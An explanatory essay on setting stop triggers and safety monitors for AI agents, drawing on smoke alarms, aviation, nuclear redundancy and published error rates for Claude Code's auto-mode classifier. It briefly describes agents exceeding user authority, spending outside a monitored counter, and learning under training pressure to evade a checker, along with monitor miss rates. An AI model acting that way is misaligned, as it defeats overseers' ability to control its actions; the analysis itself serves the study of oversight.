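A fire alarm's trigger works even though the engineers who set it don't try to predict a fire's path, which depends on draughts, open doors and what the sofa is made of. NIST found that alarms of either type gave people time to escape from most of the house fires it studied.

Triggers can also work on fires unlike those in the tests. The European test fires date from the 1980s, when buildings contained less plastic, so Chagger burned modern materials such as nylon, polycarbonate and flame-retardant foam in front of twelve approved detectors. In the 23 fires that gave a fair test, the detectors responded 270 of 276 possible times (97.8%). Several of those fires produced smoke outside the range of the European test fires, and nearly all the detectors still responded.

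However, the 97.8% includes late responses, which may not leave people enough time to get out. When ABS, a hard plastic, smouldered, two of the twelve detectors still hadn't sounded by the end of the test, when the smoke had reached 6.5 dB/m, more than three times the standard's limit.

These results are enough to defeat the simplest argument against stop checks, which is that nobody can write a stopping condition for a learned system because nobody wrote its behaviour. Nobody wrote the behaviour of a burning sofa either, or that of the F-16's pilot. But a defender of the comparison still has to show that an AI agent resembles a fire in the ways that make smoke alarms work. There are at least five of these:

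1. The hazard has a known physical signature.
2. Testers can produce the hazard safely, as often as they like.
3. The hazard doesn't change in response to the detector.
4. The detector's working doesn't depend on the hazard.
5. People know what to do when the alarm sounds.

### Spending limits

The owner's $200 limit meets all five conditions with only small reservations, and in one respect it's better than a smoke alarm. It applies directly to spending, which is what the owner wants to control, whereas a smoke alarm detects smoke as a proxy for fire. An alarm can mistake smoke from cooking hamburgers for a fire, but no harmless activity looks like spending $200.

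The loop is easy to test, since a programmer can send it a thousand made-up bills and check that it halts at the right total every time. The agent may change how it spends, but any purchase that goes through the loop adds to the count. The counter runs outside the model and doesn't depend on it. When the loop halts the job, the owner loses some unfinished work.

The counter will miss money that doesn't go through the loop, such as purchases the agent makes with a payment card it finds saved on a supplier's website. A smoke alarm has the same weakness when a fire starts behind a closed door. The owner has to find out where money can leave and put a counter there, much as they would put another alarm behind the door.

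### Judging harm

R5, the rule against unacceptable damage, is a much poorer match, and it does worst on the signature. Nearly all burning materials release particles or gases, so one cheap sensor can cover both a sofa and a wastepaper basket. Unacceptable damage has no common by-product. For example, deleting an active customer's account takes the same command and the same time as deleting a dead one, and leaves the same kind of log entry. These deletions are harder to tell apart than cooking and a fire, because they differ only in facts about the customer, which the database may not contain.

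The owner could combine several narrow detectors so that no single one has to catch everything. One could watch for bulk deletions, another for reads of tables that the job doesn't need and a third for data leaving the network. This is sensible, and some smoke alarms combine two sensors for the same reason, but both have the same drawback. If any detector can halt the agent, the false alarms add up: ten independent detectors that each halt one harmless night in a hundred would together halt nearly one in ten. The combination also covers only the kinds of damage that somebody thought to build a detector for.

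The defenders' best answer is that staged incidents can serve as test fires for the checker. The owner can copy the database, decide in advance which accounts on the copy are active, and have a script delete some of them in various ways. She knows what the checker should do in each case, nobody gets hurt, and she can repeat the test whenever she likes.

Fire laboratories test the least sensitive alarms at their worst angle, and she should likewise concentrate on the kinds of damage her checker has been worst at detecting. She also needs harmless cases, like the hamburgers in the fire tests, because without them a checker that halts every job would get a perfect score. One such case is a night on which 3,000 accounts really are dead.

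Some simple arithmetic shows how much such tests can establish. If a checker misses a fraction p of incidents, its chance of catching all of n staged ones is

(1 − p)^n

A checker that misses 3% of incidents has about a 5% chance of catching all 100 incidents in a staged test. So a checker that catches all 100 probably misses fewer than 3% of real incidents, provided that they resemble the staged ones.

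That proviso is much easier to meet for fires. Foam burns in a laboratory much as it burns in a bedroom, and physics explains why a sensor that responds to one kind of smoke will respond to similar kinds. Even so, Cleary ran several trials over a month to get foam to smoulder roughly as the standard prescribes, and found that the same foam could give different smoke depending on how it smouldered. No comparable theory lets us predict whether a check that catches a staged deletion will also catch a kind of damage that nobody has imagined. The Road Runner Blocker did well at blocking deaths like those in its examples but let through the one in the top corner of the screen.

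A fire also can't learn to evade a detector, but an AI agent could if its training rewards behaviour that gets past the checker. The agent would then be more like airline passengers who cover the smoke detector in the toilet so they can smoke. Airlines rely on laws against tampering as well as on the detector itself.

Hazards can change without any such pressure. Foam replaced cotton and horsehair in sofas for reasons that had nothing to do with smoke alarms, and the standard was slow to catch up. NIST ran its house fires in 2004, a task group began discussing new tests in 2008, the standard included them in 2015, and they took effect in June 2024. Companies replace language models far more often than people replace sofas. But defenders can point out that staged incidents are easy to repeat, so the owner could run the whole set every time she changes the model and update the checker the same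 day. I think that is a good answer for ordinary changes, as long as somebody notices when the incidents have become outdated. NIST could discover the problem with foam by burning furniture and timing it, but the owner would need to know which new kinds of damage to stage.

The comparison is also weaker where the checker depends on the agent it monitors. A smoke alarm has its own battery and sits on the ceiling, away from most things that catch fire. Mains-powered models often have a backup battery in case the power fails. A judge model that relies on the agent for its evidence is less independent. The owner may also switch the checker off after a few needless halts, as some people remove the batteries from smoke alarms after false alarms.

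When a smoke alarm sounds, people know to leave the building, and a false alarm usually wastes only a few minutes. Engineers know roughly how long leaving takes, so they can set the trigger to allow enough time to escape. An AI system's owner can't do the same if a single command deletes 3,000 customer records in under a second, because there is no time between the first sign of trouble and the harm. The checker would have to hold the command before it runs, which is more like a locked door than an alarm. Stopping may also be unsafe, because an agent halted in the middle of a merge may leave orders attached to no customer.

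For R5, the comparison supports using a collection of narrow detectors, tested on both staged incidents and harmless jobs. It gives little reason to expect that a single trigger could detect "unacceptable damage" in general.

### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) uses the same image, but to discuss how the public would come to take the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) seriously, not to describe a detector that halts a machine. AGI means AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work people do.

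The essay starts from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Three quarters of the students who sat alone reported it, compared with one in ten of those who sat with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky argues that people in a group look to one another to see whether there is an emergency, but try to appear calm while they do, and so mislead one another.

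On this view, a fire alarm matters more as a public signal than as evidence of fire. Smoke coming under a door may be stronger evidence than a ringing bell, but when the bell rings, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it too, so nobody feels foolish for walking out. Yudkowsky argued that no event before AGI would serve as such a signal, because experts would go on disagreeing and each advance would look unimpressive once people understood how it worked. He added that even inventors can misjudge how close they are. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that people wouldn't fly for another fifty years, and the two of them flew in 1903. Yudkowsky concluded that people who wait for an unmistakable signal before preparing will wait too long.

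Katja Grace, who studies forecasts about AI, replied in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021) that groups can get past this kind of paralysis without a single decisive signal. This has happened with many public dangers. For example, governments restricted smoking and agreed to phase out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer after evidence had built up over years, without any single alarm. Yudkowsky could answer that both problems developed slowly enough for people to argue before acting, and that AGI might not. His warning therefore depends on how fast AI develops as well as on how people behave in groups.

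The owner can halt her clean-up agent at $200 whether or not anyone agrees about AGI, so neither position settles whether she can set a trigger for it. Even if everybody accepted a public signal, she couldn't use it to decide which deletions to block.

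## Where to set the trigger for an AI system

Nobody has written a standard for R5 like the one smoke-alarm makers have to meet, so the owner has to choose her own trigger. Suppose her checker gives each action a score from 0 to 1 and halts the agent when the score reaches a set level. A score of 0.8 needn't mean an 80% chance of harm. To estimate the actual chance, she could collect past actions that scored about 0.8 and count how many turned out to be harmful. She then has to decide how likely harm must be to justify a halt.

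### What each mistake costs

Let p be the probability that carrying on will cause harm, C_false the cost of a needless stop and C_miss the cost of the harm. A halt wastes C_false only if nothing was wrong, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. The expected cost of carrying on is p × C_miss. Halting is cheaper when

p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

and rearranging this gives

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

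If missing a harm is as bad as stopping needlessly, the checker should stop the system once harm is more likely than not. If a miss is 999 times as bad as a needless stop, the checker should stop the system once the probability of harm passes 0.1%.

Any trigger the owner chooses implies how much worse a miss is than a needless stop. If she sets it at 10%, she is treating a miss as nine times as bad, whether or not she has worked that out, and even though she may feel she can't put a price on her customers' goodwill.

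The rule assumes that a halt prevents all the harm. If a halt prevents only a fraction r of it, r × C_miss replaces C_miss and the trigger should be higher. If the halt comes after the deletion, r is zero, and no probability is high enough to justify halting.

Some designers build caution into the signal itself. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (Sharifi, Stocco and Briand, 2024) describes a monitor for software that steers a taxiing drone by camera and must keep it within 5 metres of the centre line. The monitor forecasts a range of possible distances from the line and acts on the high end of that range, because a missed violation can do so much harm. This has the same effect as setting a low trigger. For example, if the monitor acts whenever at least 0.1% of the forecast lies beyond 5 metres, its trigger is a 0.1% forecast probability of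 a violation.

### When nearly every alarm is false

Suppose a company runs 1,000,000 agent sessions, of which 100 are harmful. Its checker catches 95% of the harmful sessions and raises a false alarm in 0.5% of the others. It therefore catches 95 harmful sessions, misses 5 and halts about 5,000 harmless ones. Only about 1.9% of its alarms (95 of roughly 5,095) are real.

This looks like a bad checker, and many people would be tempted to ignore it. But suppose a false stop costs $20 and a miss costs $20,000. The rule puts the trigger at 20 / 20,020, or about 0.1%, and 1.9% is well above that. The totals confirm it:

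| Policy | False stops | Misses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never stop | $0 | $2,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Stop at every alarm | $100,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| Stop every session | about $20,000,000 | $0 | about $20,000,000 |

The company is also right to let sessions without an alarm run, because only about one in 200,000 of them is harmful.

The result depends heavily on the base rate, the share of sessions that are harmful. If only one session in the million were harmful, a checker with the same error rates would still cause needless stops costing $100,000 but would prevent only about $19,000 of harm on average, so the company would do better to switch it off.

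The 1.9% is an average over all the alarms, so it can't be used to decide whether the trigger should be a little lower or higher. That depends on the sessions close to the trigger. If lowering it slightly would catch one more harmful session but add 600 false alarms, the company would spend $12,000 to save $20,000. If lowering it another step would add 2,000 false alarms for one more catch, the company would spend $40,000 to save the same amount, so it should not take that second step.

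The $20 also has to cover the later effects of a false stop. If 98 alarms in 100 are false, the people who review them may start dismissing them without looking, much as households take the batteries out of smoke alarms. The cost of each false alarm then includes part of the damage done when someone ignores a real one.

### Two hundred checks in one night

A false-alarm rate of 0.5% per session is very different from 0.5% per step. If the checker examines each of 200 steps and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false stop is

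1 − 0.995^200 = 63%

In practice, errors tend to cluster, because a checker that misjudges one harmless command will often misjudge similar ones. This clustering lowers the figure, but the owner can't count on it.

She could instead divide the allowed false-alarm rate among the checks. If each of the 200 checks has a false-alarm rate of 0.0025%, the chance of a false alarm during the night can't exceed 0.5%, whether or not the errors are independent. But each check then needs very strong evidence from a single step, so a long series of mildly suspicious steps would never trigger it. The owner also has to fix the number of steps in advance.

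A sequential test adds up the evidence from step to step. Suppose that 2% of a healthy agent's commands fail, compared with 10% of a malfunctioning agent's. The test keeps a running score that starts at 1. Each failed command multiplies the score by 0.10 / 0.02 = 5, and each successful one multiplies it by 0.90 / 0.98, or about 0.918. For a healthy agent, the average multiplier is

0.02 × 5 + 0.98 × 0.918 = 1

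so the score doesn't grow on average. If the checker halts the agent when the score reaches 200, the chance that it ever halts a healthy agent is at most 1 in 200, or 0.5%, however many commands the agent runs. Four failures among the first 17 commands would be enough to reach 200.

This limit is known as Ville's inequality, and a gambling example shows why it holds. A gambler starts with $1 and can make only fair bets. If she had a better than 1-in-200 chance of ever reaching $200, she could plan to quit as soon as she got there and would leave with more than $1 on average, which is impossible with fair bets.

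A weakness of this simple version is that good behaviour early in the night makes the checker slower to halt the agent later. After 100 successful commands in a row, the score has fallen to about 0.0002, and if the agent then breaks, it takes nine failures in a row to trigger a halt.

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) presents a method that reduces this problem. The method monitors a barrier certificate, a function that assigns a number to each state of a machine. The number should be at least 1 in every unsafe state, and on average it should never rise as the machine runs. If these conditions hold and the number starts at 0.02, the machine has at most a 2% chance of ever reaching an unsafe state. But the conditions can fail in use if developers trained the function on data.

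The monitor tests whether the number really doesn't rise on average. After each step it multiplies its score by

1 + λ × (new number − old number)

where λ is the size of the bet, which the monitor sets before it sees the step. It gives recent steps more weight and stops betting while the number has been falling, so a quiet start uses up less of the score. The alarm sounds when the score reaches 1/α. As long as the certificate is valid, the chance of an alarm during the run is at most α, and this remains true at whatever moment somebody decides to stop and look.

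A "false alarm" here is an alarm raised while the certificate is valid. A real alarm means that the certificate has probably failed, not necessarily that an accident is approaching. The guarantee also covers only one run at a time. With a limit of 0.5% a night, the owner could have up to an 84% chance of at least one false stop in a year, if the nights are independent. Cao and colleagues suggest dividing the allowed false-alarm probability among the runs. A limit of 5% for the whole year would raise the halting score from 200 to 7,300. With the failed commands above, the checker would then need six failures close together instead of four, which is a fairly small increase.

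The threshold can also change during a run. An impatient monitor starts with a low threshold that rises, while a patient one starts with a high threshold that falls. Cao and colleagues compared both with a constant threshold on a robot policy, using three tasks and six kinds of fault, such as a constant push on the robot's hand. Without any stop, the arm left its safe workspace in 83 of 180 faulty runs, or 46%. This fell to 10.6% with the impatient monitor, 22.2% with the constant threshold and 36.1% with the patient monitor.

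The impatient setting weakens the guarantee by raising the upper limit on false alarms from 10% to about 27%, although the monitor raised none in the test's fault-free runs. Even this monitor was too slow for some faults, where the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had gathered enough evidence.

### Uber's one-second wait

A cruder way to avoid acting on false alarms is to wait before responding to any alarm. Uber did this in its self-driving test cars. On 18 March 2018, one struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, confirms that the automated system was in control.

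According to Smart Cities Dive, the NTSB found that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a pedestrian or "other", so it couldn't predict her path. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

At that point a feature called action suppression activated. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* explains that Uber's engineers had added it to prevent needless extreme manoeuvres after false alarms. It delayed any planned braking for one second while it alerted the safety driver and returned control to her. She began braking after the car hit Herzberg.

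The wait used up about one of the remaining 1.2 seconds. Hard braking slows a car by roughly 15 miles an hour every second, so braking at once would probably have made the impact much less severe. It might not have prevented the collision, since a car at 40 miles an hour needs two seconds or more to stop. The system had already lost more than four seconds by failing to predict Herzberg's path. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told the NTSB its revised software would have identified her and started braking more than four seconds before the impact, though this is the company's account of its own product.

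A wait can be reasonable if false alarms usually clear up within a second and somebody else can act in the meantime. Here the safety driver was watching a video on her phone, and less than five months earlier Uber had reduced the number of safety drivers in each test car to one. A fixed wait also ignores how much time is left. One second is a fifth of the available time when the hazard is five seconds away, but most of it when the hazard is 1.2 seconds away. The F-16's system also waits, but only until the last safe moment.

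### What a stop achieves

The cost rule requires a figure for how much a stop saves, which people who evaluate checkers often leave out. Two studies from October 2026 measured or calculated this figure.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, studied monitors that predict when a simulated robot arm is about to fail at a task. The researchers recorded 1,562 runs, 262 of which failed, and saved the exact state of the simulation at regular intervals. They then restarted from saved states 128,340 times to test different actions, such as carrying on or having the arm let go, pull back and try again. This let them see what an intervention would have achieved.

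Researchers testing monitors for robot arms set each monitor's trigger on one set of runs to give false alarms in 5% of successful runs, then measured the rate on other runs. A monitor that counts the steps since the arm last made progress had a false alarm rate of 7.25% with one robot policy and 7.04% with another. A learned monitor that reads the policy's internal activations had a rate of 26.5%, more than five times its target, probably in large part because it faced tasks that weren't in its training data. An owner who sets a trigger using last month's jobs may also get more false alarms than intended on this month's.

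Even the 7.25% was far too high for these robots. When the monitor raised an alarm, the robot would reset and start again. About 14% of runs failed, and the monitor caught 88% of those, but it did so on average at step 133 of 220. Stopping there saved only the last 87 steps, which the researchers valued at about 0.09 of a reset. A false alarm cost about 1.24 resets, because the robot needed a reset and another attempt. The break-even false-alarm rate is the ratio of failures to successes, multiplied by the average saving per failure and divided by the cost of a false alarm:

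(0.137 / 0.863) × (0.88 × 0.09) / 1.24 = 1.0%

The cost rule gives the same answer. With costs of 1.24 and 0.09, the robot should reset only if it is more than 93% likely to fail. About two-thirds of this monitor's alarms were real, far more than the 1.9% in the database company's case, but acting on them still gave worse results than never intervening. A clock that ended every run at step 168 did less damage than the monitor.

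The conclusion holds for a narrow case. Every failure in the study was a timeout, so a miss wasted some time but broke nothing. If a miss could have let the arm crush someone's hand, C_miss would have been enormous and the same monitor well worth having. Failures were also fairly rare in the two main conditions. With a weaker policy that failed 34% of the time, the learned monitor sometimes saved money.

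The response to an alarm also mattered. With one policy, only 14 of 66 failed runs contained any point from which continuing had a good chance of success. Adding the scripted recovery raised that to 34. Using the recovery instead of a full reset also made the monitors' alarms 3 to 13 times less wasteful, but they were still not clearly worth acting on in the main conditions.

*RESCUE* also shows a flaw in AUROC, a common measure of accuracy. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The step-counting monitor had an AUROC of 0.979. But every failed run lasted the full 220 steps, while successful runs ended sooner, and a longer run gives the score more chances to reach a high value. Ranking the runs by length alone gave an AUROC of 1.000, though nobody can know a run's final length while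 it is still going. When the researchers compared scores from an early part of each run, the monitor's AUROC fell to 0.637.

The other study, Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, is about language-model agents that start a task again when a monitor predicts failure. Let q be the chance that the current attempt will succeed, and s the chance that a fresh attempt will succeed with the budget that remains. If the monitor detects a share τ of the failures and interrupts a share φ of the successes, restarting changes the success rate by

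(1 − q) × τ × s − q × φ × (1 − s)

The first part covers the failures that a restart rescues, and the second covers the successes that it ruins. For example, when q is one half, a monitor that is right 90% of the time (τ = 0.9 and φ = 0.1) lowers the success rate by 5 percentage points if a fresh attempt never succeeds. With the same accuracy, it raises the success rate by 35 points if a fresh attempt succeeds 80% of the time.

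Jain and Vedam also ran agents 194 times on 19 programming problems, but they tested restarts at a fixed point, not a trained monitor. On the first seven problems, restarting after 16 model calls seemed to help one model by 2.29 points. The whole gain came from a single failed attempt on one problem, and it disappeared when they added new problems. For a second model, the same rule cut the success rate from 69% to 26%, because that model usually needed more than 16 calls. They then compared restarting with continuing at several points in each problem, using strict statistical limits. They didn't have enough data in any of the 103 comparisons to establish which was better.

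### How many tests a low miss rate takes

Harmless sessions are plentiful, so a company can measure its false-alarm rate well. The miss rate is harder because it requires harmful cases. Catching all 100 staged incidents put it below about 3% in the earlier example. For n cases without a miss, the same arithmetic gives a limit, with 95% confidence, of about

3 / n

An owner who wants to show that her checker misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 harmful cases therefore needs to test it on about 30,000 of them without a single miss. If it misses one, she needs about 47,000.

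One in 10,000 sessions in the company's traffic is harmful, so collecting 30,000 harmful sessions would take 300 million sessions, and the company would have to stage the harmful ones instead. The company doesn't need nearly this much precision, since a miss rate of 5% was good enough to save it $1.8 million. Someone guarding against a harm that must never happen needs that precision but probably can't get it by testing.

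Small tests leave much uncertainty about the true rate. Jain and Vedam gave agents 60 model calls instead of 30 on four hard problems to see whether any would succeed late. None of the 20 attempts first succeeded after call 30, but the true rate of late success could still have been as high as 13.9%, by the exact version of the same calculation.

### The error rates of Claude Code's auto mode

Few companies publish error rates for a checker that works on real agents. Anthropic did so in March 2026 for its programming agent. In auto mode, a classifier decides whether to approve risky actions, instead of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two stages. A fast filter, instructed to block if in doubt, checks each action that reaches the classifier. If the filter flags an action, the model checks it again, this time reasoning before it decides. The table shows the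 share of harmless actions blocked and the share of dangerous actions missed.

| Test cases | Number | Error | Filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' real actions | 10,000 | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| Invented attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but misses more dangerous actions. Whether it is worth having depends on how often actions are dangerous and how much each kind of error costs. Suppose one action in 10,000 is dangerous. For every 10,000 actions, the second stage prevents about 810 needless blocks and adds about 0.1 misses, if the dangerous actions resemble the 52 real ones. It is then worth having unless a miss costs more than about 7,800 times as much as a needless block. If a needless block costs 10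 cents, that threshold is $780, and an agent can easily do more damage than that. Without the second stage, though, a user would meet 17 needless blocks in every 200 actions and might well switch the checker off.

Anthropic limits the disruption from false alarms by letting the agent continue after a block. The agent receives the reason and looks for another way to do the job. The software stops the model only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, then calls the user, or ends the process if no user is there. If a single block ended the session, a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action would cut short about 55% of jobs with 200 independent actions.

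The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true figure for such actions may be anywhere from 8% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

In August 2026, Anthropic compared the classifier with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom was shown one plainly dangerous command among routine approval requests (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). The testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). The testers' block rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They were working in a test environment with nothing of their own at stake, so they may have been less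 careful than users would be with their own files. Even so, the gap is very large, and it supports using a checker that misses 11% of dangerous commands if the alternative is a tired person clicking "approve".

Anthropic also had the safety company Apollo Research attack the classifier with invented cases. After improvements, the miss rate on these cases fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns that this isn't the miss rate in ordinary use. It also reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, include a block, and cites this as evidence that auto mode is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks. The figure alone can't show that, because it includes both correct blocks and false alarms.

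An outside test gave much worse results. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an experiment with 128 scenarios that varied, among other things, how much an action could affect and how risky its surroundings were. Auto mode blocked 27 actions that exceeded the agent's authority and let 115 through, a miss rate of 81%. It also blocked about 20% of acceptable actions. The miss rate may be high partly because some actions, such as edits to files inside the project, never go to the classifier, but it was still 70% among those that did. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because another model made most of the judgements about which actions were acceptable, with people checking them.

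These miss rates range from 5.7% to 81% across versions of the same product, and the kind of case seems to explain most of the difference. The classifier does best when the action is plainly wrong, like sending passwords to a stranger's website, and worst when the answer depends on what the user meant. The clean-up job is closer to the second kind, because the owner did ask for accounts to be deleted and the checker has to work out whether she meant these ones. If she used 5.7% in the cost rule for R5, she would probably be far too optimistic.

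## Whether a separate checker is independent of the system it checks

Suppose the owner's agent does something harmful on one night in 1,000, and her checker missed 1% of the incidents she staged. If the checker also misses 1% of the harms the agent really causes, harm will get past it on one night in 100,000. But if the agent and the checker share a weakness, the agent will tend to go wrong in the same cases that the checker misjudges, and harm could get through as often as one night in 1,000.

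Running the checker as a separate program doesn't guarantee that it is independent of the system it checks. The two can run on different machines and still share a faulty sensor, a misunderstanding of the job or training data.

### One complex part and one simple part

Nuclear engineers have the same problem. The Sizewell B power station in the UK has two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody could plausibly claim that so much software had no faults, so the requirement was that it fail on no more than one in 1,000 occasions when the reactor has to shut down. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler.

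Multiplying the failure rates of two such systems would underestimate how often both fail, because some demands are harder than others. Suppose that 1% of demands are hard, that each system fails on 10% of the hard ones, and that neither fails on the rest. Each system then fails on one demand in 1,000, and multiplying gives one joint failure in a million demands. But both systems fail on 1% of the hard demands, which is one demand in 10,000, or a hundred times as many.

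Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a way round this for cases where one part is so simple that it may have no faults at all. If A is the complex part and B the simple one, then

P(both fail on a demand) ≤ p_A × p_B

where p_A is the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and p_B is the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that it has some fault that could make it fail. The argument has three steps:

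1. Both parts can fail together only if B is imperfect, because a perfect B never fails.
2. To be cautious, assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does.
3. Whether B has a fault was settled when engineers built it, so A's failure on a particular demand is no evidence about it. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied.

If p_A is 1/1,000 and p_B is 1/100, both parts fail together on at most one demand in 100,000. The 1/100 means, roughly, that if engineers built and verified a hundred such parts in the same way, about one would have a fault, not that B fails on one demand in a hundred. The evidence for such a figure comes from B's simplicity, proofs about its design and tests without a failure. If B fails even once in those tests, it is imperfect and the engineers have to replace it.

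The argument also assumes that nothing can make both parts fail together, such as a shared sensor or a wrong idea of what the reactor needs. Littlewood and Rushby allow for this by adding a probability C that such a common cause exists:

C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B

They suggest 1 in 100,000 for C, which doubles the figure in the example to about 2 in 100,000. The total can't fall below C, however good A and B are. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later extended the approach to a simple part that is only "quasi-perfect".

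The owner's arrangement differs slightly because her agent does all the work and the checker only watches. Littlewood and Rushby give a similar bound for this case. The rate of harm that gets past the checker is at most the agent's rate of harm multiplied by p_B, plus the rate of failures caused by anything the agent and checker share.

This bound helps a lot with R2, because a p_B of 1/100 seems a modest assumption for a program as short as the $200 counter. It doesn't help with R5, because any classifier or judge model that has missed even one harmful case is imperfect, so p_B is 1 and the bound equals the agent's own rate of harm. Such a checker may still catch most harm, but the owner has to measure how much.

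### Needless stops and a false belief about a stall

A checker that misses nothing may still halt the system needlessly, so Littlewood and Rushby give it a separate probability of imperfection for false alarms. The rate of needless stops is at most

M + F × q_B

where q_B is the probability that the checker has any fault that could cause a needless stop, F is the rate of needless stops if it does, and M covers shared mechanisms such as sensors. The agent's reliability doesn't appear in this formula, because a needless stop is entirely the checker's doing. If needless stops are dangerous and nobody has measured F, Littlewood and Rushby suggest that q_B may have to be as low as one in a million. For misses, they think one in 1,000 is already useful.

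Two incidents on Airbus aircraft show the limits of these formulas. In May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays temporarily went blank. The aircraft was rolling at more than 40 degrees a second, a rate that the designers of a monitor had considered physically implausible. The monitor therefore treated the data as evidence of a fault in the system carrying it, which triggered a reset. The monitor worked as specified, so a proof that its software was correct wouldn't have helped.

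A checker loses much of its independence if other equipment ignores it whenever the system it watches appears to be working. In February 2005, two engines on an A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The two computers that moved the fuel both had faults. A third device measured the fuel levels independently and could generate a warning, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed completely. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably did this to prevent false alarms.

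### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

If no part is simple enough to be perfect, engineers can try to make the parts different from one another. In N-version programming, several teams write programs from the same specification, and a majority vote decides the output. In the 1980s, supporters commonly assumed that these programs would fail independently.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested this. They asked 27 students at two universities each to write a program for a simple anti-missile system that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests. The researchers then ran each one on a million more and compared its output with that of a program they had already tested heavily.

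Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right in 99% of tests. But more than one program failed in 1,255 tests, when only about 127 such tests would be expected if the programs had failed independently at their individual rates. In two of the 1,255 tests, eight programs failed.

The shared mistakes weren't careless. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but can fail when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer, when testing whether three points lie on a straight line, forgot that the angle they form can be 180 degrees. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs, and the common faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed affected programs from both universities.

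Having several versions still helps. From the published counts, we can calculate that in a random group of three programs, at least two would fail together on about 37 tests in a million, so a majority vote couldn't be trusted on those tests. An average single program fails on about 700 in a million, so voting would be nearly twenty times better. If failures were independent, however, the figure for three programs would be about one in a million. Someone who assumed independence would have been right to use three programs but would have underestimated their failure rate by a factor of more than thirty.

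Knight and Leveson warn that their result comes from a single small problem. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of making inaccurate statements about it. The dispute is hard to settle for life-critical systems, where it matters most. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, a NASA study by Butler and Finelli, argues that experiments can't justify assuming independence when the required failure rates are extremely low. By the rule of three in the previous section, showing that two programs fail together less than once in a billion cases would take three billion tests without a joint failure.

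Writing several versions of a program used to be expensive, but language models have made it cheap, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with it again. Versions written by the same model have even more in common than programs written by students at two universities.

### When the checker is also a language model

Two learned systems can share mistakes without sharing a line of code. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure of this called CAPA. It starts with how often two models give the same answer, then subtracts the agreement that their accuracy alone would produce:

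κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For questions with k possible answers and models with accuracies a_1 and a_2, the chance agreement is

a_1 × a_2 + (1 − a_1) × (1 − a_2) / (k − 1)

The full measure uses the probabilities the models assign to each answer, but it also works with the answers alone. A score of 0 means the models agree only as often as independent models would, and a score of 1 means they always agree.

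For example, suppose two judge models each decide "stop" or "carry on" correctly 90% of the time. If they were independent, they would agree in 82% of cases and both be wrong in 1%. If they instead agree in 91%, the score is 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5, and both are wrong in 5.5% of cases, more than five times the rate for independent judges.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others to difficult exam questions, without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for each model's accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the small model was less accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (41%, compared with 51% for the Llama model).

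They also compared 130 models in groups of similar ability, using only pairs from different developers, and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern in other data. On a leaderboard of 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

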